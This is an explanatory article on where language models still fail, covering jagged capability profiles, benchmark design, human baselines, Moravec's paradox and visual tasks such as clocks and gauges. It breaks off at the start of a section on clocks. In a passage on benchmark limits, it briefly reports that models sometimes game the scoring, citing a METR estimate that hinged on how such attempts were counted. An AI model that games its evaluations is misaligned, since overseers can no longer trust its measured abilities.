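# Which tasks language models still fail at, and why

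## What the capability frontier is

A language model is a computer program that takes in text, and now usually images, and writes text in reply. The best known are OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A model's capability frontier is the boundary between the tasks it can do to a stated standard and those it cannot. This boundary is not where we would expect it to be from our experience with people.

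In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had resisted mathematicians since 1859. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) lists among recent advances a formalisation of the generalised hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A month earlier, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) had tested 25 models on 522 questions about photographs and video clips. The questions need no special training, and people got 93.1% of them right, while the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%.

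One test item shows a photograph of a long shelf of bound law journals and requires the model to judge whether two more white books would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) reports that in each of three attempts, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered that there was too little space. Elorian is one of the two companies that built the test.

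### How developers make and test a model

The first stage is pretraining. The developer starts with a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and feeds it text from the internet, books and computer code. The network predicts the next word of a passage, and an algorithm then adjusts the values slightly to make the actual next word more probable. After a huge number of repetitions, the network has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning from patterns in the text. But the text covers some subjects much more than others. Metz (2026) points out in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* that the internet holds comparatively little about what happens in the physical world.

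In a later stage, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a task, often several times, and an automatic check accepts or rejects each result. The check may compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or run a set of tests on a program. Training then makes whatever led to the accepted attempts more likely. The method suits mathematics and programming better than tasks such as creative writing, where no such check exists. Developers also train models on examples of good answers and on people's ratings.

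An agent is a language model that works in steps rather than stopping after one reply. It uses tools, sees the results and continues until it judges the task finished. An agent told to repair a program might open some files, change a line, run the tests, read the error message and try something else. The harness is the software around the model that makes this possible. It gives the model its tools, memory and instructions, and determines how much of the earlier work the model can still see at each step.

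A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Many benchmarks come with a human baseline, the measured performance of specified people on the same tasks under specified conditions. In the test by Guo and colleagues, twenty annotators and the models all wrote free-form answers, and an answer counted only if it met every point on a list that a person had written for that question. Reviewers threw out any question they could not agree on, and only 522 of 3,466 drafts survived, so the high human score is partly a result of this selection. But the reviewers' criteria did not favour questions that models get wrong, and the gap of nearly 40 points between people and models is much too large for the selection to explain.

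### Four things that "the model failed" can mean

Where the frontier lies depends on which system is tested and what standard it must meet. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model by itself from the whole system with its tools and interface, which may do considerably better. The standard matters because a system that reads most documents correctly is inside the frontier if that is good enough, but outside it if a single error is unacceptable.

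A reported failure therefore has several possible explanations. The model may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but use it unreliably. It may also have an ability that nobody has elicited, where elicitation is the effort to get a model to show what it can do through prompting, tools or training. Or the model may have lacked a tool or a fact that the task required. All four can happen with the same photograph of a dial. Suppose the photograph shows a pressure gauge with its needle somewhere between 4 and 6 bar, and the model gives the wrong pressure.

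*Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) introduced a benchmark for reading gauges and other instruments, which it describes as requiring fine-grained perception, a little quantitative reasoning and basic arithmetic. The strongest models of the time read only about 30% of the instruments correctly, yet named the unit and the type of instrument more than 90% of the time, according to Papernotes' summary of the paper. Such models can recognize a pressure gauge but lack the ability to judge where a thin line sits against a scale, and asking again will not fix this. Training might help, and the same project used reinforcement learning to train a model on 3,900 synthetic images of instruments with known readings.

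Newer models can have abilities that older ones lacked. In *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (April 2026), Graesser and Xu reported that Google's previous model for robots succeeded on 23% of instrument readings and the new one on 86%. Google used its own test, so these figures can't be compared with the 30%. Models still had trouble with ordinary clocks that month. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the best score on a benchmark of analogue clocks at 50.1%, and also reported a gold-medal performance by a Google model at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

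Now suppose instead that the model reads the gauge correctly on three attempts out of four. It has the ability but is unreliable. Evaluators separate ability from reliability by asking the same question repeatedly and measuring both how often at least one attempt succeeds and how often all of them do. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance that all *k* succeed is *p*^*k*. With *p* = 0.9 and *k* = 4, these are 99.99% and about 66%. The first figure matters to a company that can check each answer and discard the bad ones, while the second matters to one that sends every reading straight to a control room.

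Kelly and colleagues applied both counts to 544 elementary questions, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. They scored 100% on the lenient count, which requires at least one success in four, and averaged 85.8% on the strict count, which requires consistent success across a family. So nearly all of these models' failures were lapses in something they could do. The researchers had built each family around a question that at least one of five leading models had already got wrong, so the 85.8% measures reliability on known weak spots. Reliability on elementary questions in general is presumably higher.

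Elicitation is harder to pin down. A model asked only for the number on a gauge may misread it, but answer correctly if told to locate the tip of the needle first and then the nearest mark on either side. Such choices can greatly change scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of game-like puzzles that come without instructions. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. The same model scored 38.3% when OpenAI ran it with settings that kept the reasoning and summarised older material, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes.

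In September, GPT-6 Astra's score again depended on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% in the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes of its own choosing. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports 99.9% in a harness from OpenAI. By December a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100%, again only with the provider's set-up, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, accepts scores as a measure of a model's real ability if they come from general-purpose settings that any customer can switch on, but not if they come from a harness that someone built for the benchmark or that contains knowledge of its format. That distinction seems sensible, because a harness of the second kind contains part of the solution.

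The remaining possibility is that the model lacked something external, either a tool or a fact. In the tests that Graesser and Xu report, the new model's success rate rose from 86% to 93% once it could zoom into the picture and run small programs to work out proportions. But if the unit is printed on a plate outside the frame, or if the plant's engineers know that this gauge sticks at 3 bar and never wrote it down, the model will get the pressure wrong however well it reads dials, and so would a person new to the plant.

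These distinctions help explain the bookshelf failure. Three models gave the same wrong answer on every attempt, so unreliability is not the problem. No fact was missing, since people answered from the same photograph. Poor elicitation is a more plausible explanation, but Guo and colleagues found that more reasoning and better tools brought only modest gains across the benchmark. The models of October 2026 therefore probably lacked the ability. A success would have shown that they had it, but failure in this set-up does not rule it out, and they may succeed with a different harness.

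### Where the word "jagged" comes from

Much of the vocabulary goes back to an experiment with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026). The results first appeared as a working paper in September 2023, when there was almost no rigorous field evidence on how generative AI affects professional work, according to Harvard D3's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). Each consultant did a first task unaided, to give a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short course on prompting.

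About half the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe, in 18 steps that GPT-4 had handled well in pretests. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the steps, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers. Graders gave the unaided group an average of 4.4 out of 10, and the two GPT-4 groups 5.7 and 5.9. The other half used figures and interviews to solve a business problem, which the researchers had chosen to lie outside GPT-4's frontier. The correct answer was reached by 84% of the unaided consultants, 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also taken the course. Across both GPT-4 groups, consultants were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those working unaided, though they finished sooner and their answers scored higher for coherence.

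The authors called the frontier jagged because tasks that look equally hard to a knowledge worker can fall on opposite sides of it. Their evidence for tasks beyond the frontier is a single problem, selected for the purpose and given to people using a model from April 2023. It cannot show how much consulting work was beyond the frontier then, or where the frontier is today. The authors also designed the problem so that GPT-4 would need human guidance to solve it, so the result partly reflects how well people guided the model. The finding that still applies is that many specialists, working on familiar material, could not tell when to stop trusting the model.

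"Jagged intelligence" is a slightly newer term. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, used it in a post on 25 July 2024 to describe the odd fact that the best models could solve complex mathematics problems but still fail at "very dumb" ones. His example was a model that wrongly answered whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Ethan Mollick replied with a link to the consulting study, which he had co-written, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across the phrase before. O'Toole (2026), who reconstructed the exchange in *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence* for the American Dialect Society's mailing list, thinks he probably had.

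The meaning has shifted a little. The consulting study drew its frontier around a person using AI, and asked whether the help made that person's work better or worse. Morris and colleagues compare the model's own performance with that of people, and propose an index of the difference. Jaggedness in this sense is unevenness relative to humans, so a model that was worse than people by the same margin at everything would count as perfectly smooth, even though people are uneven too. A jagged system is awkward to work with because the usual inferences fail. In people, skill at one thing is often a fair guide to skill at similar things, but The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* notes that this does not hold for AI.

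### What an explanation has to do

Lists of blunders go out of date quickly. In Metz's account a software engineer told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive; they advised him to walk. Metz adds that by April 2026 many of the weaknesses Karpathy and others had pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 were gone. To know where the next failures will be, one needs some idea of why they occur. There are five main proposals:

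- Humans owe some skills, such as seeing and grasping, largely to natural selection and use them without conscious effort, so the text that models learn from contains little about how to exercise them.
- Some tasks are long, and every further step is another chance for a mistake that ruins the whole.
- Some tasks have no cheap, quick and objective test of success, which leaves training with little to reward.
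- Some tasks depend on information that no model can reach, either because nobody recorded it in digital form or because it sits where the model has no access.
- Some cases are so rare that a model met few or none like them in training, although rare cases of all kinds together make up a sizeable share of the work.

Real tasks tend to fit several of these at once. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, mentions an experiment in which Anthropic put a Claude model in charge of a vending machine, which did not turn a profit. In hindsight, one could explain the failure by any of the length of the job, the facts the model lacked, or customer behavior that nothing had prepared it for.

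A good explanation therefore has to predict new failures and identify a change that would remove them. "Models lack common sense" fits the walk to the repair shop and the two decimals equally well, but it doesn't predict which question models will get wrong next or suggest a fix.

In *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, the blogger synthsentience tested several of Anthropic's models and found that they read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reaches the labels, but their accuracy collapses when the tip stops short, as a clock's hour hand does. On a mixed set of dials, the same models would just look unreliable. Synthsentience expects the pattern to hold for speedometers, compasses and pressure gauges. These are one person's trials on one company's models, but the claim is easy to test. Anyone can pick out the gauges with short needles in advance, and if the explanation is correct, lengthening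 the needles in the photographs should remove most of the errors.

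## Measuring how uneven a model is

Trials with clocks and gauges can show why a model fails at one kind of task, but not whether its abilities as a whole are more uneven than another model's. That comparison requires a list of tasks and a common scale for the results. In January 2026, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed plotting a model's unevenness as a "jaggedness profile" and summarising it with a number, the "jaggedness index".

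### The jaggedness index

The evaluator first has to decide what to list. They can list cognitive abilities such as reasoning and memory. Psychologists have long tested these in people, and ten or twenty categories are enough, but a model that passes a memory test may still do badly at work that requires memory. Practical skills such as writing or coding are more useful to someone deciding whether to use a model, but it is hard to know where to stop listing them. One European catalogue has about 14,000. The evaluator can also list what people use models for. This interests policymakers most, but the list changes as the economy does and always lags behind what models can do.

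The next step is to convert each score into human standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If people's scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the mean. For task *i*, let *x*ᵢ be the model's score, *μ*ᵢ the human mean and *σ*ᵢ the human standard deviation. The converted score is

*z*ᵢ = max(−*C*, min(*C*, (*x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ))

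The fraction is the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the human mean. The rest of the formula clips extreme values at a limit *C*, which Morris and colleagues set at 3 in their illustration. Without clipping, a task like long multiplication, at which computers are vastly better than people, would swamp all the others. The *z*-scores together form the jaggedness profile, and the index *J* is their standard deviation:

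*J* = √[ (1/*N*) Σ (*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)² ]

Here *N* is the number of tasks and *z̄* is the mean of the *z*-scores. *J* is zero for a perfectly smooth model, and it can't exceed *C*.

Morris and colleagues give an example using two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is an American mathematics contest with 15 questions, on which people average 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. ARC-AGI-1, an early benchmark in the ARC series, consists of puzzles in which the solver must infer, from a few examples, the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. People average 64.2% on it, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points.

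Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 in mathematics, which gives a *z*-score of (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = +1.99. It solved 41% of the puzzles, which gives −1.02. With only two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the two *z*-scores, or 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 in mathematics and solved 75% of the puzzles, which gives +2.29 and +0.47, so its *J* is 0.91. The newer model is better at both tasks, and it is smoother because it improved more on the one where the older model was weak.

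The index *J* is hard to interpret without the profile. A model with *z*-scores of −1 and +1 has the same *J* as one with +1 and +3, although the second model beats the average person at both tasks.

### How the choice of tasks changes the result

Morris and colleagues use two tasks only to illustrate the method. Adding more tasks would not settle how uneven a model is, because *J* depends on how many tasks of each kind are included. Suppose an evaluator used nine mathematics tests and one visual reasoning test, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +1.99 on each of the nine and −1.02 on the tenth. Its *J* would fall from 1.50 to 0.90, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's on the original two tests, even though the model had not changed. If the evaluator replaced the visual reasoning test with a tenth mathematics test and the model again scored +1.99, *J* would be zero.

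Tests also have maximum scores. The most anyone can score on AIME is 15, which limits a model to +2.50 in mathematics, and Gemini 3 Pro was already at +2.29. Once a model is that close to the limit, any progress on the puzzles makes it look more even, because its mathematics score can hardly rise any further. The limit on the puzzles is lower, at +1.57, so a model that answered every question on both tests correctly would still have a *J* of 0.47.

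An index built from averages also misses unevenness within one kind of task. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models that answer one prompt correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a similar-looking one. Small changes in wording, length or formatting can cause the error. A model that solves 41% of the puzzles might fail at a few recognisable types or fail more or less at random, and its *z*-score would be −1.02 either way. Anyone who wants to explain the failures has to look at the individual puzzles.

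### Which people to compare with

The human baseline matters as much as the tasks. In the example, the two baselines come from very different people. AIME is for top scorers in earlier contests (Asia Maths Alliance), so a score of +1.99 is well above the average of a group already selected for mathematical ability. The puzzle baseline comes from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), which tested 1,729 online workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

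Most adults would presumably solve few or no AIME questions. Against that baseline, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably reach the clipping limit of 3 in mathematics, which would make its *J* 2.01. Average adults are the right baseline for testing whether models fail at things most people find easy, and experts for testing whether a model could do an expert's job. An index that mixes the two baselines is hard to interpret.

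The puzzle baseline also contains a mistake. The *z*-score should use the spread across people, but the 22.8 points that Morris and colleagues use is the spread across puzzles, which vary in difficulty. They equate −1.02 with roughly the bottom 16% of human performance, but 16.7% of LeGris and colleagues' participants solved none of their puzzles, so a model that solves 41% did better than at least that many people. Another 33.8% solved every puzzle they tried. With so many people at the two extremes, the standard deviation across people must be at least 33 points, although this figure is somewhat inflated because most people tried only five puzzles.

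The number of attempts also matters. People solved 47.8% of the puzzles on the first attempt, 60.2% within two and 64.2% within three. The example uses the three-attempt figure. The table shows *J* recalculated with one choice changed at a time.

| Choice changed | *J*, Gemini 2.5 Pro | *J*, Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (Morris and colleagues' figures) | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Nine mathematics tests and one of visual reasoning | 0.90 | 0.54 |
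| Average adults as the baseline for mathematics | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| People's first attempts at the puzzles | 1.14 | 0.56 |
| Spread of 33 points across people on the puzzles | 1.34 | 0.98 |

Gemini 3 Pro is smoother in every row, so that finding is fairly robust for these two kinds of task. The size of the improvement is not robust, since it ranges from 0.36 to 0.75.

Tools raise a similar question. Morris and colleagues compare a model by itself with unaided people, though in practice both may have calculators and search engines. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compared models with people on ARC-type puzzles, and varied whether the models saw text or images and whether they could run Python. It also examined the rules the models had inferred, because a model can reach the right grid by a rule that no person would have had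 in mind, which a score alone doesn't reveal.

A more basic objection is that people are uneven too. No actual person is at zero on every task, as the average person is by definition. *Intraindividual Variability across Neuropsychological Tests* calculated a measure very similar to *J* for older adults, using the spread of each person's 15 test scores. The average was 8.69 on a scale where 10 is one standard deviation, or about 0.87 standard deviations. In *Intraindividual Variability in Executive Function Performance in Healthy Adults*, participants took six tests of the mental skills used in planning and self-control. The gap between a person's best and worst results was more than one standard deviation for 96% of them, and more than two for 52%.

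By that standard, Gemini 3 Pro's 0.91 looks ordinary. The comparison is loose, because the tests are different and two tasks are very few. But it suggests that a model's *J* should be compared with the *J* of individual people on the same tests, not with zero. Morris and colleagues use averages over many people because they know that individuals are uneven.

Some would say that humans are only one possible reference point, which is fair when discussing intelligence in general. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, imagines a bat scientist who finds that humans have "astonishing vision, but atrocious biosonar". In practice, the human baseline is still hard to avoid, because people designed most jobs, tools and safety checks around human abilities.

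### What limits any benchmark score

*J* can be no better than the scores that go into it. Lewis's main argument is that these scores have no fixed unit. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than one who gets 4, but not 50% better. Similarly, a model that scores zero may still have some ability, and one that scores 100% may not have complete mastery. The value of a given gain also depends on the use. An autopilot's value may depend almost entirely on the last fraction of a percent, whereas a system that only occasionally makes a scientific breakthrough could still be enormously valuable.

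Converting scores into standard deviations does not remove the problem. IQ uses the same kind of scale, and Lewis points out that the steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal only because the scale defines them as equal. The order of the scores is enough to show that Gemini 3 Pro is better at puzzles than its predecessor, but calling it 0.60 less jagged assumes that a given distance means the same thing on both tests, and there is no good reason to think it does.

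Benchmark designers also tend to choose tasks that separate current models from one another, since they have little reason to keep a task that every model can do or one that none can. Lewis notes that many benchmarks released from 2024 onwards tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which the new "reasoning" models of that time were good at. A profile made from whatever benchmarks exist therefore reflects the designers' interests as well as the models' abilities.

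Faulty questions matter more when a test is nearly saturated, meaning that the best models get almost everything right. If the answer key is wrong for 3% of questions, a flawless model scores 97%, and a model that scores 99% was quite possibly trained on the key. This can happen by accident when published questions and answers end up in training data. Such contamination raises scores on some tests and not others, so it can create peaks in a model's profile that don't reflect ability.

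Human samples are often small. On average, about ten people tried each puzzle in the set that Morris and colleagues used. If the true success rate on a puzzle is 64%, a sample of ten will typically miss it by about 15 percentage points. These errors largely cancel out over 400 puzzles, but dropouts are harder to correct for. More than a quarter of participants on this set left incomplete data, and LeGris and colleagues put the true average anywhere from 55.9% to 68.9%, depending on how those participants would have done. Long tasks are difficult to test on people because they require so much skilled work. Having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours.

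Models also sometimes game the scoring. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model can complete. The estimate depended so much on how METR counted attempts to game the scoring that METR considered none of its figures robust.

### Levels in place of scores

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, profiles AI without this arithmetic. Its AI Capability Indicators have nine scales: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge with learning and memory, vision, manipulation, and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels described in words, and the fifth corresponds to the full human ability. The rating is the highest level at which AI performs robustly and reliably, according to the OECD's *Constructing a framework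 to measure AI capabilities*. Experts base it on test results, or on their own judgement where there are none.

To rate vision, the experts sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600. Half were at level 2, three were at level 4 and none was at level 5. They also collected judgements on 32 component abilities, such as detecting objects and analysing motion, and settled on level 3. The OECD puts language, creativity, and knowledge, learning and memory at about level 3, and social interaction at level 2. Problem solving is harder to place on a single scale because language models can take in a problem stated in everyday words, a level 3 ability, but the experts found them brittle and closer to level 1 in the kinds of problem they could handle.

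This approach can cover social interaction and creativity, which an evaluator calculating *J* would probably have to leave out because there are few tests of them that both people and models have taken. But the levels on different scales can't be subtracted from one another, because level 3 in vision and level 3 in language may not be equally far from human performance, and some scales use average people as the standard while others use experts. The OECD's nine ratings all fall between levels 2 and 3, but five broad levels are too coarse to show much unevenness.

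The ratings describe the general state of the art rather than any one system, and two systems can share a level for opposite reasons. GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO were both at level 2 in social interaction. GPT-4o had a strong social memory but no body, while AIBO had a body but was worse at solving social problems.

The ratings are also a poor guide to the models of late 2026, because the experts finalised them in November 2024 and the metacognition ratings refer to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026.

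The framework may outlast the ratings, because its nine scales can also describe what a job requires. In a 2026 working paper, the OECD subtracts AI's capabilities from the requirements of each occupation to produce a "gap" index. The gap is smallest for routine information processing and administrative work, and largest for occupations that require contextual judgement, an understanding of other people and responsibility for complex decisions.

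## Skills that evolution gave humans

The oldest of the five explanations for why models fall behind people comes from robotics. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this observation Moravec's paradox.

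### Moravec's argument

Moravec thought that natural selection explained the pattern. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University who rejects this explanation, quotes the main passage in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. The argument runs as follows:

1. Evolution has worked on old skills for far longer than on recent ones. The parts of the brain that handle the senses and movement embody about a billion years of experience, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old.
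2. A highly optimised skill feels effortless. It runs unconsciously and almost everyone is good at it, so people take it to be simple.
3. Effortless skills are therefore hard to build, because an engineer has to reproduce all the machinery that people never notice. Recent skills such as algebra are easier to build. They feel difficult only because our brains are not yet good at them.

The dates in the first premise are roughly right, but they don't show what evolution optimised. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, points out that the human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which is less than a gigabyte of information. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, so storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes. The genome is therefore more than 100,000 times too small to contain a finished ability to see. It can only specify the brain's general layout, how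 the brain learns, and some basic instincts. Each child then learns to see from experience, using learning methods that evolution has refined.

Erdil adds that selection greatly improves an old skill only if being better at it helps animals survive and reproduce. Basic communication is old, but being good at it is of little use to an animal when the rest of its species is bad at it. Selection therefore did little to improve it, and computers exchange information much faster than people do. Seeing and moving, the skills Moravec had in mind, are both old and valuable.

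Erdil suggests that we judge how easy a task is by how much people differ at it. One mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another, but nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as another person's. When evolution has selected strongly for a skill, almost everyone is good at it, so it looks easy. A reader of his essay objected that we have forgotten how hard we worked at walking and talking as infants. Another replied that nearly everyone learns to walk and talk with an ordinary upbringing, which isn't true of chess.

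A task can be easy for people without being an evolved skill, though. Adults read words and tell the time without effort, but both skills are recent inventions that children learn slowly at school. This distinction matters for some of the tests below.

The third premise fits the evidence least well. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) places face recognition in the top tier of a table of AI capabilities, where machines do well and sometimes better than people. Under the premise, it should be very hard to build because it is old, useful and effortless for humans. Computer vision seemed to confirm the paradox until about 2012, when researchers began training neural networks on graphics processors and object recognition improved sharply.

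Language is harder to classify. Erdil counts it as a recent skill, and finds it unsurprising that fluent chatbots arrived before autonomous robots. But almost everyone speaks fluently and without effort, so by his own test of how much people differ, ordinary conversation should be difficult for machines. Programs with hand-written rules never managed it, but neural networks did once they could learn from a large part of the internet. In both cases an evolved skill stopped being hard when developers had enough computing power and recorded examples, so the premise holds at most for skills where one of these is missing.

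### Narayanan's objections

Narayanan first objects that nobody has tested the paradox. Testing it would mean measuring how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plotting one against the other.

He thinks it looks true because of what researchers choose to work on. Some tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing noughts and crosses or judging how bright an image is, and programmers solve them with little notice. Others are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or hit songs, and attract little serious research because there is almost no progress to report. Researchers discuss the remaining tasks, such as football, which is easy for people and hard for AI, and searching the web, where the reverse is true. Anyone who looks only at these will see a strong negative correlation between how easy a task is for people and how easy it is for AI, even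 if there is none among tasks in general.

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Moravec's example of successful machine reasoning was STRIPS, a 1970s system that manipulated symbols to plan how to stack blocks. Such systems did well in small domains with complete rules but failed elsewhere. Reasoning about the open world requires common sense, which Moravec's followers list among the things that are hard for AI, so they can't also hold that reasoning is easy. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning depends on skills that evolved earlier and may not be a separate skill. He attributes AI's limits in reasoning to a lack of feedback, not to biology. A chess program gets the result as soon as a game ends, but nobody can quickly and accurately judge millions of legal arguments for a model. Mathematical proofs are closer to chess because a computer can check them step by step.

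Finally, Narayanan argues that Moravec's paradox does harm by encouraging alarm about superhuman reasoning and complacency about robots. Vision was once a standard example of a problem that would stay hard, but researchers had worked out most of the ideas that solved it before Moravec's book came out. Since new technology usually takes years to spread, Narayanan would rather prepare for what already exists than predict the next breakthrough. Waymo had driverless cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, and policymakers could have used the time since then to prepare.

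The best reply is Erdil's version of the argument, which predates Narayanan's essay. Erdil gives up the general law and accepts that difficulty for people is at best weakly correlated with difficulty for AI. He instead uses a measurable predictor, the gap in performance between the median person and the best people after equal training. The larger the gap, the sooner AI should take over the task. In December 2024 he expected AI to take over mathematics, software engineering and digital art well before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons.

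That order has held for mathematics and software, so the idea has some predictive power. But this is weak evidence for the evolutionary explanation, because both fields also have a great deal of text to learn from and automatic ways to check results. Narayanan's point about selection is a convincing objection to the general law, but it doesn't explain why any particular task is easy for people and hard for models.

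### Three readings of the claim

"Evolved skills are hard for models" can mean at least three things, and each suggests a different remedy.

| What models lack | What should help |
|---|---|
| Enough computation to match what the brain does unconsciously | Larger models, or more processing for each question |
| Training data that show the skill | More examples of the task |
| A body, or control over where to look | Letting the model move, choose its view and see the result |

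Erdil's figures suggest that models don't lag behind people at these skills simply because they are trained with too little computation. He estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, or 10²³ to 10²⁵ over the billion seconds or so before the age of 30. Frontier models already use more than this in training, and are trained on much more data than a person sees. If people are better at a skill, the brain must be learning it more efficiently. A model might still catch up with far more computation, but matching the brain's total is not enough.

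### Looking more than once

People rarely take in a complicated picture at a glance. Their eyes move from one place to another as they form and check guesses, and the path depends on what they want to know. They can miss things they don't look at directly. Radiologists, for example, never look directly at about 30% of the lung nodules they miss on chest X-rays. A language model usually encodes a picture once, as a fixed sequence of numbers. It can still shift its attention among those numbers while it reasons, which might work like looking again.

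*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this. Its benchmark, ActiveVision, has 17 tasks of three kinds. Some require counting things scattered across a picture, such as separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph. Others require following a path, such as a rope through a tangle, and listing the labels along it. The rest require comparisons, such as finding every scrap of fabric with the same outline as a template. A program generated random shapes and positions so that no short description in words would contain the answer. An image model then made each layout look like a photograph. Each task has five items, for a total of 85, and only exact answers count.

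Three people, working without tools, averaged 96.1% and took about 34 seconds per item. In July 2026 the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6% at its highest reasoning setting and got nothing right on 11 of the 17 tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 8.2% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. The differences between models amount to only a few items, so they mean little. The high human scores show that the image model had not made the pictures unusable.

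Going from no reasoning to the maximum raised GPT-5.5's score only from 2.4% to 10.6%, while its cost per item rose almost a hundredfold. It also scored 2.4% when it never saw the picture. This is evidence against the idea that models only need more computation, but it covers only longer reasoning in words, which doesn't give the model a more detailed encoding of the picture.

Models undercounted, and the shortfall grew with the number of things to count. In comparisons, they missed between 73% and 100% of the real differences, usually answering that nothing had changed. On the three tasks that require an ordered list along a path, they typically made a mistake within the first two steps and never got a whole path right. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of active looking. But a model whose only problem was failing to look back at the picture should get the first few steps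 right before making mistakes. The early errors suggest that these models also have trouble seeing exactly where things are.

The researchers also tested agents that could crop the picture, write image-processing programs and look at the results. Claude Fable 5 reached 50.6% with these tools, GPT-5.5 37.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 24.7%, taking 12 to 15 minutes per item. The tools helped most with comparisons, because a program can measure an outline. GPT-5.5 still solved only 1 in 25 path-following items.

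In one item, the agent had to count the enclosed areas in a network of beads and strands lying on cobblestones. In a connected network, the number of such areas is the number of edges minus the number of nodes, plus one. The network had 77 edges and 68 nodes, so the correct answer was 10. The agent used the right formula, but its program failed to distinguish the strands from the cracks between the stones, so it counted 67 edges and 56 nodes and arrived at 12. In another item, the program treated a shadowed hedge as a corridor in a maze. The error was easy to see in the marked-up image, but the agent accepted the route.

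GPT-5.5 looked at images 18 times per item on average in these trials, so its failures were not due to a lack of chances to look again. It may have looked in the wrong places or failed to understand what it saw. *3DHarnessBench* (2026), a test in which models write code to reproduce a three-dimensional object, distinguished between these two problems in a trial with only ten objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse when it had to choose its own views of the object and improved substantially when it received views that Claude Fable 5 had chosen, so its main weakness there was deciding where to look. MiniMax M3, a Chinese model, was also bad at using good views. Fable 5 could evidently choose useful views of an object, although it did very poorly on ActiveVision without tools.

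Zhang and colleagues tested none of the models released since July, so we can't tell from their results whether the gap has narrowed. Other visual tests suggest it has narrowed in some areas. gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI, in which models look for mistakes in photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture. The best model found 28% of the mistakes in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra found about 80% in September 2026. But a month later, GPT-6 Astra scored almost 40 points below people on Humanity's Sixth Sense, the test with the bookshelf. Scale Labs and Elorian, the two companies behind that test, analysed more than 8,500 wrong answers and attributed 94% to missed visual cues and 5% to faulty logic.

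### Clocks

Reading a clock combines an old skill, judging the angle of a line, with a convention only a few centuries old. In September 2025, Alek Safar launched ClockBench, a set of 180 clock faces. Five people read 89.1% of them correctly, while the best of eleven models read 13.3%. The median error was three minutes for people and an hour for the best model, according to Illingworth (2026) in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*.

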